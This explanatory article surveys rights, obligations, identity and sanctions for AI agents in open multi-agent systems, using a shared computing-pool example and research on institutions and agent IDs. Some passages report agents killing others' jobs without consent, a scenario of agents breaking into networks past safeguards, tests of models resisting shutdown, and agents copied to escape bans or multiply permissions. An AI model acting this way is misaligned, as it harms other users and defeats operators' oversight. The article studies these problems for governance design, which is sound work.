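# Rights, obligations and sanctions for AI agents in multi-agent systems

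## Multi-agent systems, institutions and rules

In a multi-agent system, several software agents act on the same things and so affect one another. An AI agent, in current usage, is a software system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching, booking, buying, writing code and sending messages. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and for whom it acts.

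Many multi-agent systems have a single operator. A software firm may run one agent that plans a program, another that writes it and another that reviews it. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, point out that these agents differ in function but have no objectives apart from the common product. If their work conflicts, the firm decides how to resolve it. In an open multi-agent system, agents of different operators interact, and no operator controls the others' agents. According to *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating such agents, the difference is that no person or agent has the authority simply to decide when agents of different operators disagree.

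According to *Modeling Agent Institutions*, by Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, the operator of an open system does not know in advance which agents will join or when they will leave. The operator also does not know the agents' goals, cannot access their decision-making, and cannot rely on them to follow the rules.

Agents of different owners already meet in large numbers. Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site where only AI agents post. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed about 185,000 active agents there, with more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Many such agents run on the OpenClaw software. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) notes that individual users and organisations deploy them independently, with no central system to direct them. Agents also spend money. According to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón,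 2026), by the third quarter of 2026 software had made more than 138 million payments on one blockchain through x402, a protocol for buying online services automatically, up from roughly 1,500 by mid-2025. These payments are weaker evidence that agents meet each other, since much of what they buy is data, computing power and tools, and the seller may be an ordinary web service.

### Why aligned agents still come into conflict

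In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what the people responsible for it intend. Even if every agent were aligned with its operator, the operators would still want different things. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning agents with different actors is not enough to prevent conflict between them. They distinguish conflict from miscoordination, in which agents fail to cooperate despite sharing a goal. Better communication may resolve miscoordination, but it is less effective against conflict, because an agent that understands what the others want may still do better by taking it.

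Take a pool of computing power that three operators share. Each has ten agents in it, which makes 30, and each agent may draw 10 units a round. The pool can supply 300 units, and within that limit every unit yields one unit of useful work. Above 300 the machines overload: jobs stall, crash and start again. Say that each excess unit destroys 1.5 units of work, and that the loss falls equally on all 30 agents. If one agent draws *x* units above its allowance, and all agents together draw *X* units above theirs, that agent's work for the round is

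*w* = 10 + *x* − *X*/20.

An agent that takes 20 units instead of 10 loses half a unit to the overload and finishes with 19.5. The other 29 finish with 9.5 each, and the group's total drops from 300 to 295. Each extra unit an agent takes adds 0.95 to its own total and reduces the others' combined total by 1.45. If all 30 agents take 20 units, each finishes with 5, half of what it would have had if they had all taken 10.

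Loyalty to an operator does not remove the temptation. The operator's ten agents bear only a third of the damage they do, so the operator gains when all ten overdraw:

| Other operators whose agents double their draw | Operator's work if its agents keep to 10 | Operator's work if its agents take 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 150 |
| One | 50 | 100 |
| Both | 0 | 50 |

Doubling brings the operator 50 more units whatever the others do, yet each of the three gets 100 if everyone keeps to the allowance and 50 if nobody does. The figures are illustrative, but the same pattern appears wherever overuse destroys more than it yields and the user bears only a small part of the loss. Repeated rounds can prevent overuse, because each operator has reason to hold back if the others would otherwise follow suit. But the operators must be able to see who drew what and agree on what counts as too much,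 and neither happens automatically among 30 strangers.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built something close to this pool in *Worse Together*. They set up groups of 4 to 16 simulated researchers whose jobs shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units in which AI companies meter model use. The budget was too small to meet total demand. Agents could start, shrink or kill jobs, including other researchers' jobs. A single agent serving every researcher reached 64% of the best achievable value with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 32% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. When each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could message each other, the figures were 30% and 12%. Without messaging, they were 7% and 2%. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models killed or cut back other researchers' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

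Grabbing explains only part of the shortfall, though. Most agents in the larger groups never acted, and none took on the job of ranking the work. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Runs with interference even tended to score higher than runs without it. So the experiment is better evidence that having separate representatives lowers the group's performance than that the representatives are greedy.

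A related experiment suggests that a common rule can help agents coordinate even when they serve different users. Paliskara and colleagues had four agents compete to get their users' code changes into a shared program before a release deadline. Separate agents reached 81% of the best achievable value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while a single agent reached 92% and 93%. The researchers then gave every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a lead agent that announced which change to drop, though each agent still served its own user. Both teams rose to 97%, on a small number of runs, and Opus 5 agents did about as well with the order alone.

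### Electronic institutions

A shared order of priority, with someone entitled to set it, is already a simple institution. An institution is a set of rules for a shared setting, together with the roles and procedures for applying them. Researchers in this field usually call a single rule a norm. Singh, Arrott and colleagues (2013) describe a norm as a standard of correct behaviour, and they count commitments, obligations and prohibitions as norms.

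In the 1990s and 2000s, computer scientists began to build "electronic institutions" for software agents. A favourite model was the Spanish fish market, which *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) uses to lay out the design in full. A fish market is an auction house with rules on who may trade, how goods arrive, how bidding works and who owes what afterwards. The electronic version is divided into connected "scenes": sellers deliver fish, buyers register, the auction takes place, and buyers pay. An agent enters a scene in a role, such as buyer or seller. The rules apply to roles, so designers can write them without knowing which agents will take part.

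Within a scene, a protocol fixes which messages each role may send and when. For example, in an auction with rising prices, a bid is valid only if it is higher than the one before. Messages have lasting effects. When a buyer wins a box of fish, the system subtracts the price from the buyer's credit, and the lower credit still applies in whatever the buyer does next.

The agents communicate only through governors. Each agent has its own governor, a piece of software between it and the market that holds the rules and an up-to-date record of the state of the market. The governor checks each message from its agent against both. A valid bid becomes the standing bid, while an invalid one has no effect. The governor also passes on to its agent only the facts that the agent is entitled to receive.

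None of this requires access to the agent's internal workings. The agents choose their roles, when to join and leave, what to say and where to go next, while the environment "only filters the actions they attempt", as d'Inverno and colleagues put it. This part of the design has held up best. Nobody can yet read a language model's reasoning reliably from its internals, and few operators would let a competitor inspect their agents, so rules about outward actions are about the only kind an open system can apply to everyone.

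A governor can check only what passes through it. If two buyers agree by email to keep their bids low, it receives two valid bids and cannot detect the agreement. Similarly, a message that a buyer has paid means little unless money has moved at a bank, so Fornara and colleagues insist that designers tie the institution's vocabulary to events in the outside world.

### Regimentation and enforcement

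A governor that discards invalid bids is an example of regimentation, which means making a forbidden action impossible. The alternative is enforcement, which means leaving the action possible, then detecting violations and responding to them. The response is often a sanction, a consequence that the institution or the other participants impose for a violation.

In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013) credit Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot with this field's distinction between making violations impossible, called regimentation, and responding to them after they occur. They illustrate both with a bank account. The bank's software can regiment the rule against overdrawing by refusing every withdrawal that would take the account below zero. It cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, because pen and paper lie outside the system. The bank can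 only detect the violation when the cheque comes in, and then charge a fee or close the account.

Regimentation is often the better choice when it is available, because it makes a system predictable. But Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre note in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that it is commonly criticised for making the system less flexible and less efficient. Some rules also cannot be regimented. A library, for example, cannot make it impossible to keep a book past two weeks. The paper also describes a method between regimentation and enforcement, in which the system lets an action happen, checks a condition afterwards and undoes the action if the condition fails. A database does this when it accepts an update and rolls it back on finding a conflict.

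In the computing pool, software could easily refuse an agent's eleventh unit. But an agent with an urgent job would then get only 10 units, even in a round when half the pool is idle. An exception for urgent jobs would fix that, but it would also require a rule that agents be truthful about what is urgent. Software can't regiment that rule, because it can track requests and usage but not what an operator needs. Any institution with useful rules will probably have some that software can regiment and some that it can't.

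*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compares stating a rule with blocking the action it forbids. In the experiment, a planning agent had a confidential file belonging to one organisation and a task that an outside specialist could do more profitably. Sending the file outside required approval or an authorised clean-up of its contents. With no rule in force, the agent sent it out improperly in 46 of 384 runs. With a detailed written rule in its instructions, it never tried to. With no written rule but a software guard that checked each action against the original permission, it tried in 51 runs and failed every time, and in 44 of those it went on to finish the task properly. Both arrangements prevented all violations, but the written rule did so by changing what the agent attempted, while the guard would also have stopped an agent that ignored its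 instructions. The main study used four inexpensive models, and a single planner made all the choices, so the result does not show how rival agents would treat the same rule. The experiment also did not include a sanction.

### Ostrom's principles for lasting commons

People managed shared pools long before there was software to do it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009, studied how they did so in *Governing the Commons* (1990). The cases included mountain pastures in Switzerland, village forests in Japan and irrigation channels in Spain and the Philippines. Some of these arrangements had lasted for centuries, with neither private owners nor a state in charge of the resource. Ostrom identified eight principles behind the ones that endured:

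1. It is clear who may draw on the resource, and where the resource begins and ends.
2. The rules on taking and contributing fit each other and suit local conditions.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Those who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to the users.
5. Sanctions are graduated: they start mild and grow with the seriousness or repetition of violations.
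6. Users and officials have quick, cheap and local ways to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, users organise these tasks in layers, with small groups inside bigger ones.

Ostrom offered the list to explain why some commons had lasted, and was wary of treating it as a blueprint. Designers of agent institutions still adopted it, and researchers have since tested the fifth principle on human groups and in simulated societies of AI agents.

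How much of this applies to software agents depends on how closely they resemble villagers. In Törbel, one of the Swiss cases, a rule from 1517 barred people from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to enforce because cows are easy to count and herds grow slowly. But an operator at the computing pool can start an eleventh agent, or a hundredth, in seconds, and each new agent may apparently draw 10 units.

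## Which agent is bound: identity, copies and operators

Suppose one of the three operators at the computing pool starts ten more agents, which no rule forbids. All 40 agents keep to the rule of 10 units each, and together they draw 400 units from a pool that can supply 300. The overload destroys 150 units of work, or 3.75 per agent. The operator with 20 agents finishes with 125 units, up from 100, and the other two finish with 62.5 each.

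The institution could close this gap by giving each operator 100 units, however many agents it runs. It would then need to know which agents belong to which operator, and whether two apparent operators are actually the same one. Penalties depend on the same knowledge. The institution must be able to find whoever holds a right or bears a penalty again. Otherwise, a banned party could return unrecognised, and a debt could not be collected.

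### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, separate two problems of identity. Thin identity links an AI's action to the human or organisation responsible for it. Thick identity distinguishes one AI agent from others as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Courts and markets need thin identity to hold people to account, and thick identity to penalise the agent itself.

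The paper opens with a story set in 2030. A householder lets a Claude agent speed up the home internet connection, and the agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service that runs on GPT-7. A group of small open-source Qwen agents probes the router and nearby access points. Alexa, which manages the home's devices, coordinates with the rest. Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The home has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, because some agent found weak spots and entered default passwords. Some of the data had come from MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, but nobody claims that agent, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

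The number of agents that acted depends on what is counted, and the logs aren't enough to settle it. Counting running programs gives 18 Claudes and an unknown number of others. Counting models gives Claude, GPT-7, Qwen and whatever runs Alexa and MeshBoost. Counting the parties behind them gives the householder, the GPT-7 service, MeshBoost and perhaps a stranger. Arbel and colleagues would count goals, which could give dozens of agents, or only one if everything in the story was working towards a faster connection.

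The thin question, who should answer for the break-in, is not much easier. The name in the log is only what an agent called itself. In one version that Arbel and colleagues sketch, a single criminal tricked a GPT-7 agent past its safeguards, and its Qwen helpers led an innocent Claude into a trap. In another, there was no criminal, and some agent assumed the networks were open to the public. The log entry could be the same in both. Thin identity therefore needs someone other than the agent to make a record at the time of the action.

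A pair of twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates thick identity. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead both twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty did and give her own savings to Betty before a court can take them. To deter the twins, a court has to treat them as two people in the first case and as one in the second.

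It is unclear which case describes 18 copies of Claude. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when the researchers told them that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. The evidence is weak, because the researchers also told the models in the same prompt that they would never run again, and that alone might explain the change.

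Their case for thick identity rests on the limits of holding people responsible. The person behind an agent may be abroad, dead or bankrupt, or may have taken all reasonable care and still not foreseen what the agent would do. But they also assume that penalties can deter agents. An institution may only want containment, which means limiting the harm an agent can do, whether or not it responds to penalties. It then needs to know which agents share the fault. If an attacker hijacked one of the 18 Claudes, stopping that one is enough. If the fault came from training, every agent built on the model has it, even if their goals all differ.

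### What a suspension would hit

Suppose one of an operator's ten agents at the pool draws 25 units, and the institution decides to suspend "it". "It" could mean at least four things. The smallest is a running instance, which *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines as roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction.

| Unit suspended | What stops | Whom it wrongly hits | What it misses |
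|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | One session | Almost nobody, though its user may lose unfinished work | An identical session, which the operator can start at once |
| Model | Every agent built on the model, whoever runs it | Operators whose agents kept to the rules | The same operator, once it switches to another model |
| Persistent account | Everything that acts under one login, with its balance and record | Other agents that share the login | A second account that the same operator opens |
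| Operator | All ten agents | The nine that kept to 10 units, and the people they serve | The same people, if they return through another company |

The operator is usually the best party to hold responsible by default. It can change the agent's instructions, it may have money to pay for the damage, and courts can find it. Starting another company to avoid a sanction also takes some time and paperwork, which starting another instance of the agent does not. But suspending the operator is harsh when an outsider hijacked the agent, and it does little about a fault that came with the model.

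An institution can choose more than one unit. Chan and colleagues compare an agent's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the history of that plane and information about every plane of its type. Aviation authorities can ground a single plane or the whole type. The pool could likewise stop the offending instance at once and charge the operator for the damage. It would suspend a whole model only when the same fault appears across several operators.

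### Copies, updates and backups

Even after a unit is chosen, software agents raise a problem that people don't. An operator can copy an agent, update it, merge it with another or restore it from a backup. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how each of these operations can create rights that nobody granted.

Their example is an agent that may spend 100 units and run one payment job at a time. It produces two modified versions of itself, and a checker confirms that each stays within the original's limits. If both inherit the original's permissions, the pair can spend 200 units and run two jobs at once. Copies can also combine their permissions. If one may read confidential data and the other may send messages outside, together they can leak data, although nobody approved that combination.

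Zhu and Wang's rule is that "Forking creates principals, not authority", where forking means splitting one agent into several. A ledger that the agents cannot alter tracks one sum:

spent so far + what all live versions may still spend ≤ the original grant.

If the agent has spent 30 of its 100 units when it forks, its two successors split the remaining 70, perhaps as 40 and 30. The ledger switches the old version off and the new ones on in a single step, so the old and new versions can never spend at the same time.

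An operator might also restore a backup from before the agent spent the 30 units, and the restored copy's memory may show 100 units left. The ledger registers this copy as a new version with a new serial number and gives it no more than the 70 units that remain. Otherwise, any operator could recover spent units by restoring a backup.

Each version's record also lists all its ancestors. When the institution revokes an ancestor's permission, every descendant fails its next check, even if it was offline at the time of the revocation, so nobody has to find each copy. When a new version simply replaces an old one, the new version stays valid.

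In this scheme, an agent's copies split its spending rights, but a ban on the agent applies to every copy. Otherwise, operators would copy agents to gain more spending rights or to escape bans.

Debts need different treatment because a creditor should not lose a claim when the debtor splits in two, or collect it twice. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, tested one solution in a simulation. They copied the route-planning skill of 16 agents and ran the same 64 tasks under three sets of rules. The first made each copy a new supplier with its own duties and income. The second treated the copies as extra capacity, without accounts, that the original owner licensed out. The third made each copy a successor that shared its source's duties but not its balance. Under this third set, a task bound the source and all its copies, and whichever one did it was paid and released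 the others.

The technical record of the work was identical in all three runs, down to the completion times, but one set of rules ended with 24 economic participants and the other two with 40. The software does not determine whether a copy is a newcomer, a tool or an heir, so the institution has to decide. Because every task in the simulation succeeded, it provides no evidence on what happens when a whole family of copies defaults.

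Updates can make it unclear whether a sanctioned agent is still the same agent. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) imagine a developer whose "Model A" is under sanction. The developer shifts its parameters by 1 percent, releases it as "Model A.1" and starts with a clean reputation. They note that there is no agreed threshold at which a modified agent becomes a new one. Zhu and Wang's ledger doesn't need a threshold because every change, however small, produces a new version that keeps its ancestry.

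Merging agents is still an unsolved problem. Zhu and Wang allow each version only one parent, and Gurney and Morstatter leave merged agents to future research. Under a cautious rule, a merged agent would inherit every ban on either parent. That could penalize a blameless agent, but its operator would at least have chosen the merger.

Zhu and Wang's prototype made the right decision in all 32 of their test cases, and an independent checker caught all 28 records that they had deliberately corrupted. These results test the logic, but the guarantees hold only if every action that matters passes through the ledger and every copy is recorded on it. In an open system, an operator can copy an agent to another machine and present the copy as a new agent. Questioning the copy won't help much, because two copies with the same memories can give the same answers about who they are, even though only one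 is the authorised successor (*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, 2026). The copy can presumably also lie to hide its past.

### The price of free names

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much a community loses when anyone can return under a new name. They had eBay and online support groups in mind. In their model, players are paired at random each round, and each cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up the history of any name, but a new name is free. In each round, a fraction *α* of the players leaves for good, and the same number of newcomers arrives.

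With permanent names, players can easily sustain cooperation by cheating those who cheated in the previous round and cooperating with everyone else. If players can change names freely, a player can cheat, gain an extra 1 and return as a newcomer. The community can deter this by having newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them. A cheated newcomer gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If players tend to stay for a long time, established players need to cheat newcomers about half the time, because the expected loss of 1 then cancels the gain from cheating.

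Dues are wasteful, since the newcomer loses 2 and the established player gains only 1. The average payoff per round is

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*),

where full cooperation would give 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. A community could threaten to stop all cooperation after a single offence, for example, but then the first slip of the keyboard would ruin everyone.

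Distrust of newcomers is therefore a rational response to free names, but it harms honest newcomers. The loss is under 3 percent if players stay for 20 rounds on average, and 14 percent if they stay for four. The proof covers only values of *α* below 0.3, so it doesn't apply to agents that exist for only one task. Dues could hardly work on those agents anyway, because they have no future standing to protect. Their operators do, which is another reason to keep the record in the operator's name.

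An entry fee can replace the dues, and it wastes nothing if the money is put to good use. But a single fee works poorly when players differ in wealth. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which players stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. A rich player gains an extra 1 by cheating, so the fee would have to exceed 100 to deter it. A poor player gains only about 10 over its whole stay, so it would never join. Among AI agents, a fee large enough to matter to a trading firm could keep out every hobbyist. The price of a new name also limits how severe a penalty can usefully be, since an operator facing a penalty above that price can start again under a new name.

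Friedman and Resnick preferred names that nobody can replace. An intermediary gives each person one name per community, after checking that the person hasn't had one before. It signs the name without seeing it, as one might sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so it knows that a person has a name but not which one. People can still use other names, but everyone will treat those with suspicion. The scheme requires the intermediary to tell people apart at the start. It can't do this with software, since any number of copies can be identical, so it would have to issue names to operators.

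### IDs, registries and deposits

Current remedies attach the agent to something harder to duplicate than software, such as a company, a web domain or a sum of money.

In Chan and colleagues' proposal, an ID consists of a unique identifier for one instance of an agent and information about that instance, which could include safety test results, past incidents and links to the instance that created it. User accounts can't replace such IDs because they distinguish between users, not between agents. An ID is trustworthy only if nobody has altered it in transit, the supposed issuer really issued it, and it belongs to the instance presenting it. Ordinary encryption and digital signatures deal with alteration and forgery, but it is harder to stop one instance from using another's ID. Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID to each output, but a signature shows only that the sender holds a secret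 key, and whoever copies an agent may be able to copy its key as well. Even an ID that meets all three conditions is no evidence that the agent will behave well.

Chan and colleagues recommended limited trials of agent IDs in high-stakes settings, such as payments. They wanted services to stay open to agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on how fast those agents may act.

A registry links an identifier to a responsible person. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop in August 2026 that works like a licence plate. The operator registers its agent with a third party and receives an identifier that doesn't reveal who the operator is. A trading partner can ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask the registry for details such as what the agent may do and who authorised it. If the agent causes harm, the injured party can trace the agent through the registry.

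This would provide thin identity, as long as the registered person is really in control and not a front. It wouldn't stop a banned operator from registering again unless the registry also checks for repeat applicants. If each trading partner sees a different identifier, as the proposal's term "pairwise" suggests, two markets could not compare their records of an agent without the registry's help. This would protect privacy but make an agent's reputation harder to track across markets. Easier tracking would be dangerous too, because attackers might use IDs to target particular agents and their users, a possibility raised in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025).

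The Agent Name Service, an open standard, is further along. It builds on internet domain names and the certificates that websites already use, and adds a public log of registrations. The Linux Foundation took it in on 10 November 2026, and 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026) reports eleven supporting organisations and early use on some platforms. According to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the published specifications are still drafts. A successful check shows that the agent's name belongs to a certain domain, that its registration is current, and that the other side holds the right key. It doesn't show who owns the domain or whether the agent is honest. Domains are also cheap, and an owner can create as many subdomains as it likes, so one owner can have many verifiable names.

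Company credentials are better at keeping identities scarce. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees the codes that identify companies in financial transactions, wants to extend them to agents that make payments. McConvey (2026), in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, describes the aim as showing who sent an agent, what it may do and for how long. Such a credential can establish which organisation authorised an agent, but not whether that organisation was still in control when the agent acted. It is also little use to a private person without a company.

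No common system for identifying AI agents existed by late 2026. In February, the US standards agency NIST was still asking basic questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), including whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for one task. By the end of October it had published a blog post of design principles, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) that the US government had no unified way to identify agents across its agencies. Hadfield and colleagues call the existing efforts "early-stage".

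A deposit requires less knowledge of who the operator is. The operator puts down money for each name and loses it if the agent breaks the rules. Honest operators get their money back, which they wouldn't with an entry fee. The deposit proves only that someone had money to risk. It ties up a larger share of a poor operator's funds than a rich one's, and it can't cover damage that exceeds the amount deposited. Hadfield and colleagues' design doesn't include a deposit. Friedman and Resnick mention the idea in a footnote and say its main drawback is that a central authority has to decide when an operator loses the money, and people on the internet often distrust such authorities.

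## Rights to take part, and how they compare with citizenship

Once it is clear whose agents are whose, the computing pool still needs rules on what those agents may do there. A participation right is something an institution entitles an agent to do or have within it, such as entering, using a resource, voting or appealing. Granting one doesn't commit anybody to a view about the agent's moral worth, just as a car park may reserve a bay for a particular car because a driver needs it.

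### Four meanings of "a right"

In 1913 the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for four different relations and reasoned badly as a result. Each relation holds between two parties, so whenever one has a right, the other is in a matching position.

| Relation | What the holder has | The other party's position | In the computing pool |
|---|---|---|---|
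| Claim | Someone owes it something | A duty | The scheduler must supply an agent's 10 units when it asks |
| Liberty | It has no duty to refrain | No claim that it refrain | An agent may take idle units, but nobody has to leave it any |
| Power | It can change rights or duties | A liability to the change | An agent can transfer 3 of its units to another, which may then ask for 13 |
| Immunity | Someone else cannot change its rights | A lack of power | No rival operator can lower an agent's allowance |

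"A right to use the pool" could mean a claim or a liberty, and the difference matters in rounds when agents request more than the pool holds. Suppose an agent asks for 10 units and gets 6. If it has a claim, the scheduler has failed in a duty, and the operator can demand the other 4 or some compensation. If it has only a liberty, the scheduler had no duty to supply all 10, so the operator can demand neither.

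Claims and immunities are also easy to confuse. In the overnight-budget experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, some agents killed other researchers' jobs. A claim against interference would make that a violation, but an immunity would not, because it only prevents a rival from changing the victim's entitlements. A claim is not secure without an immunity, though, since a rival with the power to change the rules could remove the claim and then kill the job lawfully.

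### When an act counts

An agent can send the message "I vote for 8 units each" at any time, but whether that counts as a vote depends on the institution. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot formalised this idea in 1996 under the name "institutionalised power". Certain agents, usually because of their role, can create or change facts within an institution by performing a particular act. For example, a registrar can marry two people by saying certain words, but a wedding guest can't marry them by saying the same words.

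Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, worked this out for agents that share a pool. They translated six of Ostrom's eight principles into logical rules that a computer can run. Under their rule for voting, agent *a* has the power to vote on motion *m* at time *t* if

the ballot on *m* is open at *t*, and *a* is a member at *t*, and *a* has not yet voted on *m*.

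Similarly, a demand for resources counts only if it comes from a member that has made no other demand in that round and is not under a sanction. Anyone else can transmit a demand, but Pitt and colleagues treat it as "noise", and it never joins the queue.

The power to vote would be useless if nobody had to count the votes, so in this design, closing the ballot obliges the agent in charge, the "head", to declare the result the votes produce. A valid demand likewise obliges the head to allocate whatever the current method prescribes. In Hohfeld's terms, the member uses a power and gains a claim against the head.

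Power is also different from permission. Pitt and colleagues describe two methods for excluding members. Under the first, a single officer has the power to exclude anyone, but has permission to do so only once the member's sanctions have reached a set level. If the officer excludes a blameless agent, the officer breaks a rule, but the exclusion still takes effect. Under the second, the power itself depends on a vote of the members, so an exclusion without a vote has no effect. A single officer can act faster, which matters while an agent is doing damage, but a blameless agent excluded this way stays out until somebody reverses the decision.

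Withholding a power from an agent prevents only acts that exist because of the rules, such as voting, demanding and appointing. Drawing computing resources is a physical act, so an agent with a leaked password can draw 25 units even if it has no power to demand them. The pool then has to rely on enforcement.

### Separable rights

Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom showed in 1992 that ownership of a resource is a bundle of at least five rights, which communities routinely divide among different people. Access is the right to enter and enjoy a resource without using it up. Withdrawal is the right to take something from it. Management is the right to regulate its use and make improvements, and exclusion is the right to decide who gets access. Alienation is the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion.

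The computing pool could divide them like this:

| | Access | Withdrawal | Management | Exclusion | Alienation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Working agent | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scheduling agent | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the other operators agree |

The auditing agent can read the usage logs but cannot run a job. The scheduling agent can decide which jobs go first, within limits that the operators set, but has no jobs of its own. Each of Schlager and Ostrom's standard positions adds a right to those below it, from the "authorised user", who may enter and withdraw, to the "owner", who has all five rights. The scheduling agent doesn't fit this order because it manages a resource that it cannot draw on. This arrangement is attractive for software because the scheduler has no jobs to favour. By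 contrast, the lead agent in the release-deadline experiment by Paliskara and colleagues served a user of its own.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, extend the idea of unbundling from property to the rights and responsibilities of persons. One of their examples is "sanctionability without suffrage", where a community could penalise an agent without giving it a vote.

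Some of the old distinctions are harder to apply to software, though. Reading a web page seems to count as access, since the page is still there for the next reader, but reading at a high enough volume uses up server capacity and becomes withdrawal. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports the foundation's finding that agents run by OpenAI crawled millions of its pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May 2026. An institution that offers free access to agents therefore needs a rate limit, even if it has never needed one for people.

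Rights that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Donnat, in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, describes six "gates" between the human and AI economies: legal standing, finance, digital services, the physical world, scarce resources such as computing power, and the labour market. An institution can open a gate, close it, or let through only agents with certain verified properties. Access to finance matters much more if the agent can also earn money by selling its work and spend it on more computing power. Whoever opens one gate therefore has to know which others are open, and different organisations control them. Donnat offers this as a design space and has not tested it, but the point that rights interact is hard to dispute. Zhu and Wang's copied agents, one able to read secrets and the other to send messages, are a small example of the same problem.

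### Tests for admission

Pitt and colleagues describe two ways to admit a member. A gatekeeper can apply published criteria, such as a maximum number of past violations or a minimum time since the last one, or it can use its own judgement. If the criteria are published, operators know in advance what they have to do, but dishonest operators also know what to fake. A gatekeeper using its own judgement can detect the deception, but it has a reason to reject applicants it competes with.

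Whichever method an institution uses, it can look for several kinds of assurance:

| Test | What it can establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible operator | Someone will answer for the agent's acts | The operator is a front, or cannot pay |
| Demonstrated competence | The agent could do the task under test conditions | The operator changes the agent afterwards |
| A deposit | Money is available if the agent does damage | The damage exceeds the deposit, or honest operators can't afford it |
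| A trial period | The agent behaved well on real work for a while | The operator waits until the trial ends |
| A sponsor | An existing member is willing to vouch for the agent | The sponsor and the applicant are secretly the same party |

Each test addresses a different concern, so a high score on one can't make up for failing another. An excellent coding agent with an untraceable operator is still a bad risk, because nobody will repair the damage it causes. A sponsor is useful only if it has something to lose, for example if it shares the penalty for the newcomer's first violations. Otherwise members could sell recommendations.

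Competence tests are less reliable for language models, which can do the right thing many times and then do something unexpected. Libera.Chat, a network of text chat channels, assumes in its policies that a language model may "spuriously" take any action allowed by its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools (*Monthly General Meeting, July 2026*, 2026). On that view, a good test result is no reason to give an agent tools it doesn't need, and the gatekeeper should consider what the agent can do as well as what it usually does.

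Donnat's account of autonomy could make that question more precise. It separates eight functions that an agent may perform with more or less independence, including planning, execution, memory and "orchestration", which means creating and managing other agents. Two agents with the same overall level of autonomy can pose quite different risks. The computing pool, for example, might admit an agent that plans freely but require human approval before it starts another agent, because new agents would strain the pool.

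### How Wikipedia admits bots

The English Wikipedia has long allowed bots to work alongside human editors, fixing links, reverting vandalism and doing other repetitive work. As of May 2024, its bot policy combined three of the five tests: a responsible operator, demonstrated competence and a trial.

An operator posts a public request describing exactly what the bot will do. The operator should be an editor in good standing with experience of that kind of work, and must show that the bot is harmless and useful and that the community wants the task done. Other editors can comment and ask questions. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of technically skilled editors approved by the community, will usually allow a short trial, during which the operator checks the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes. The group then approves or declines the task. Simple, uncontroversial requests can skip the trial.

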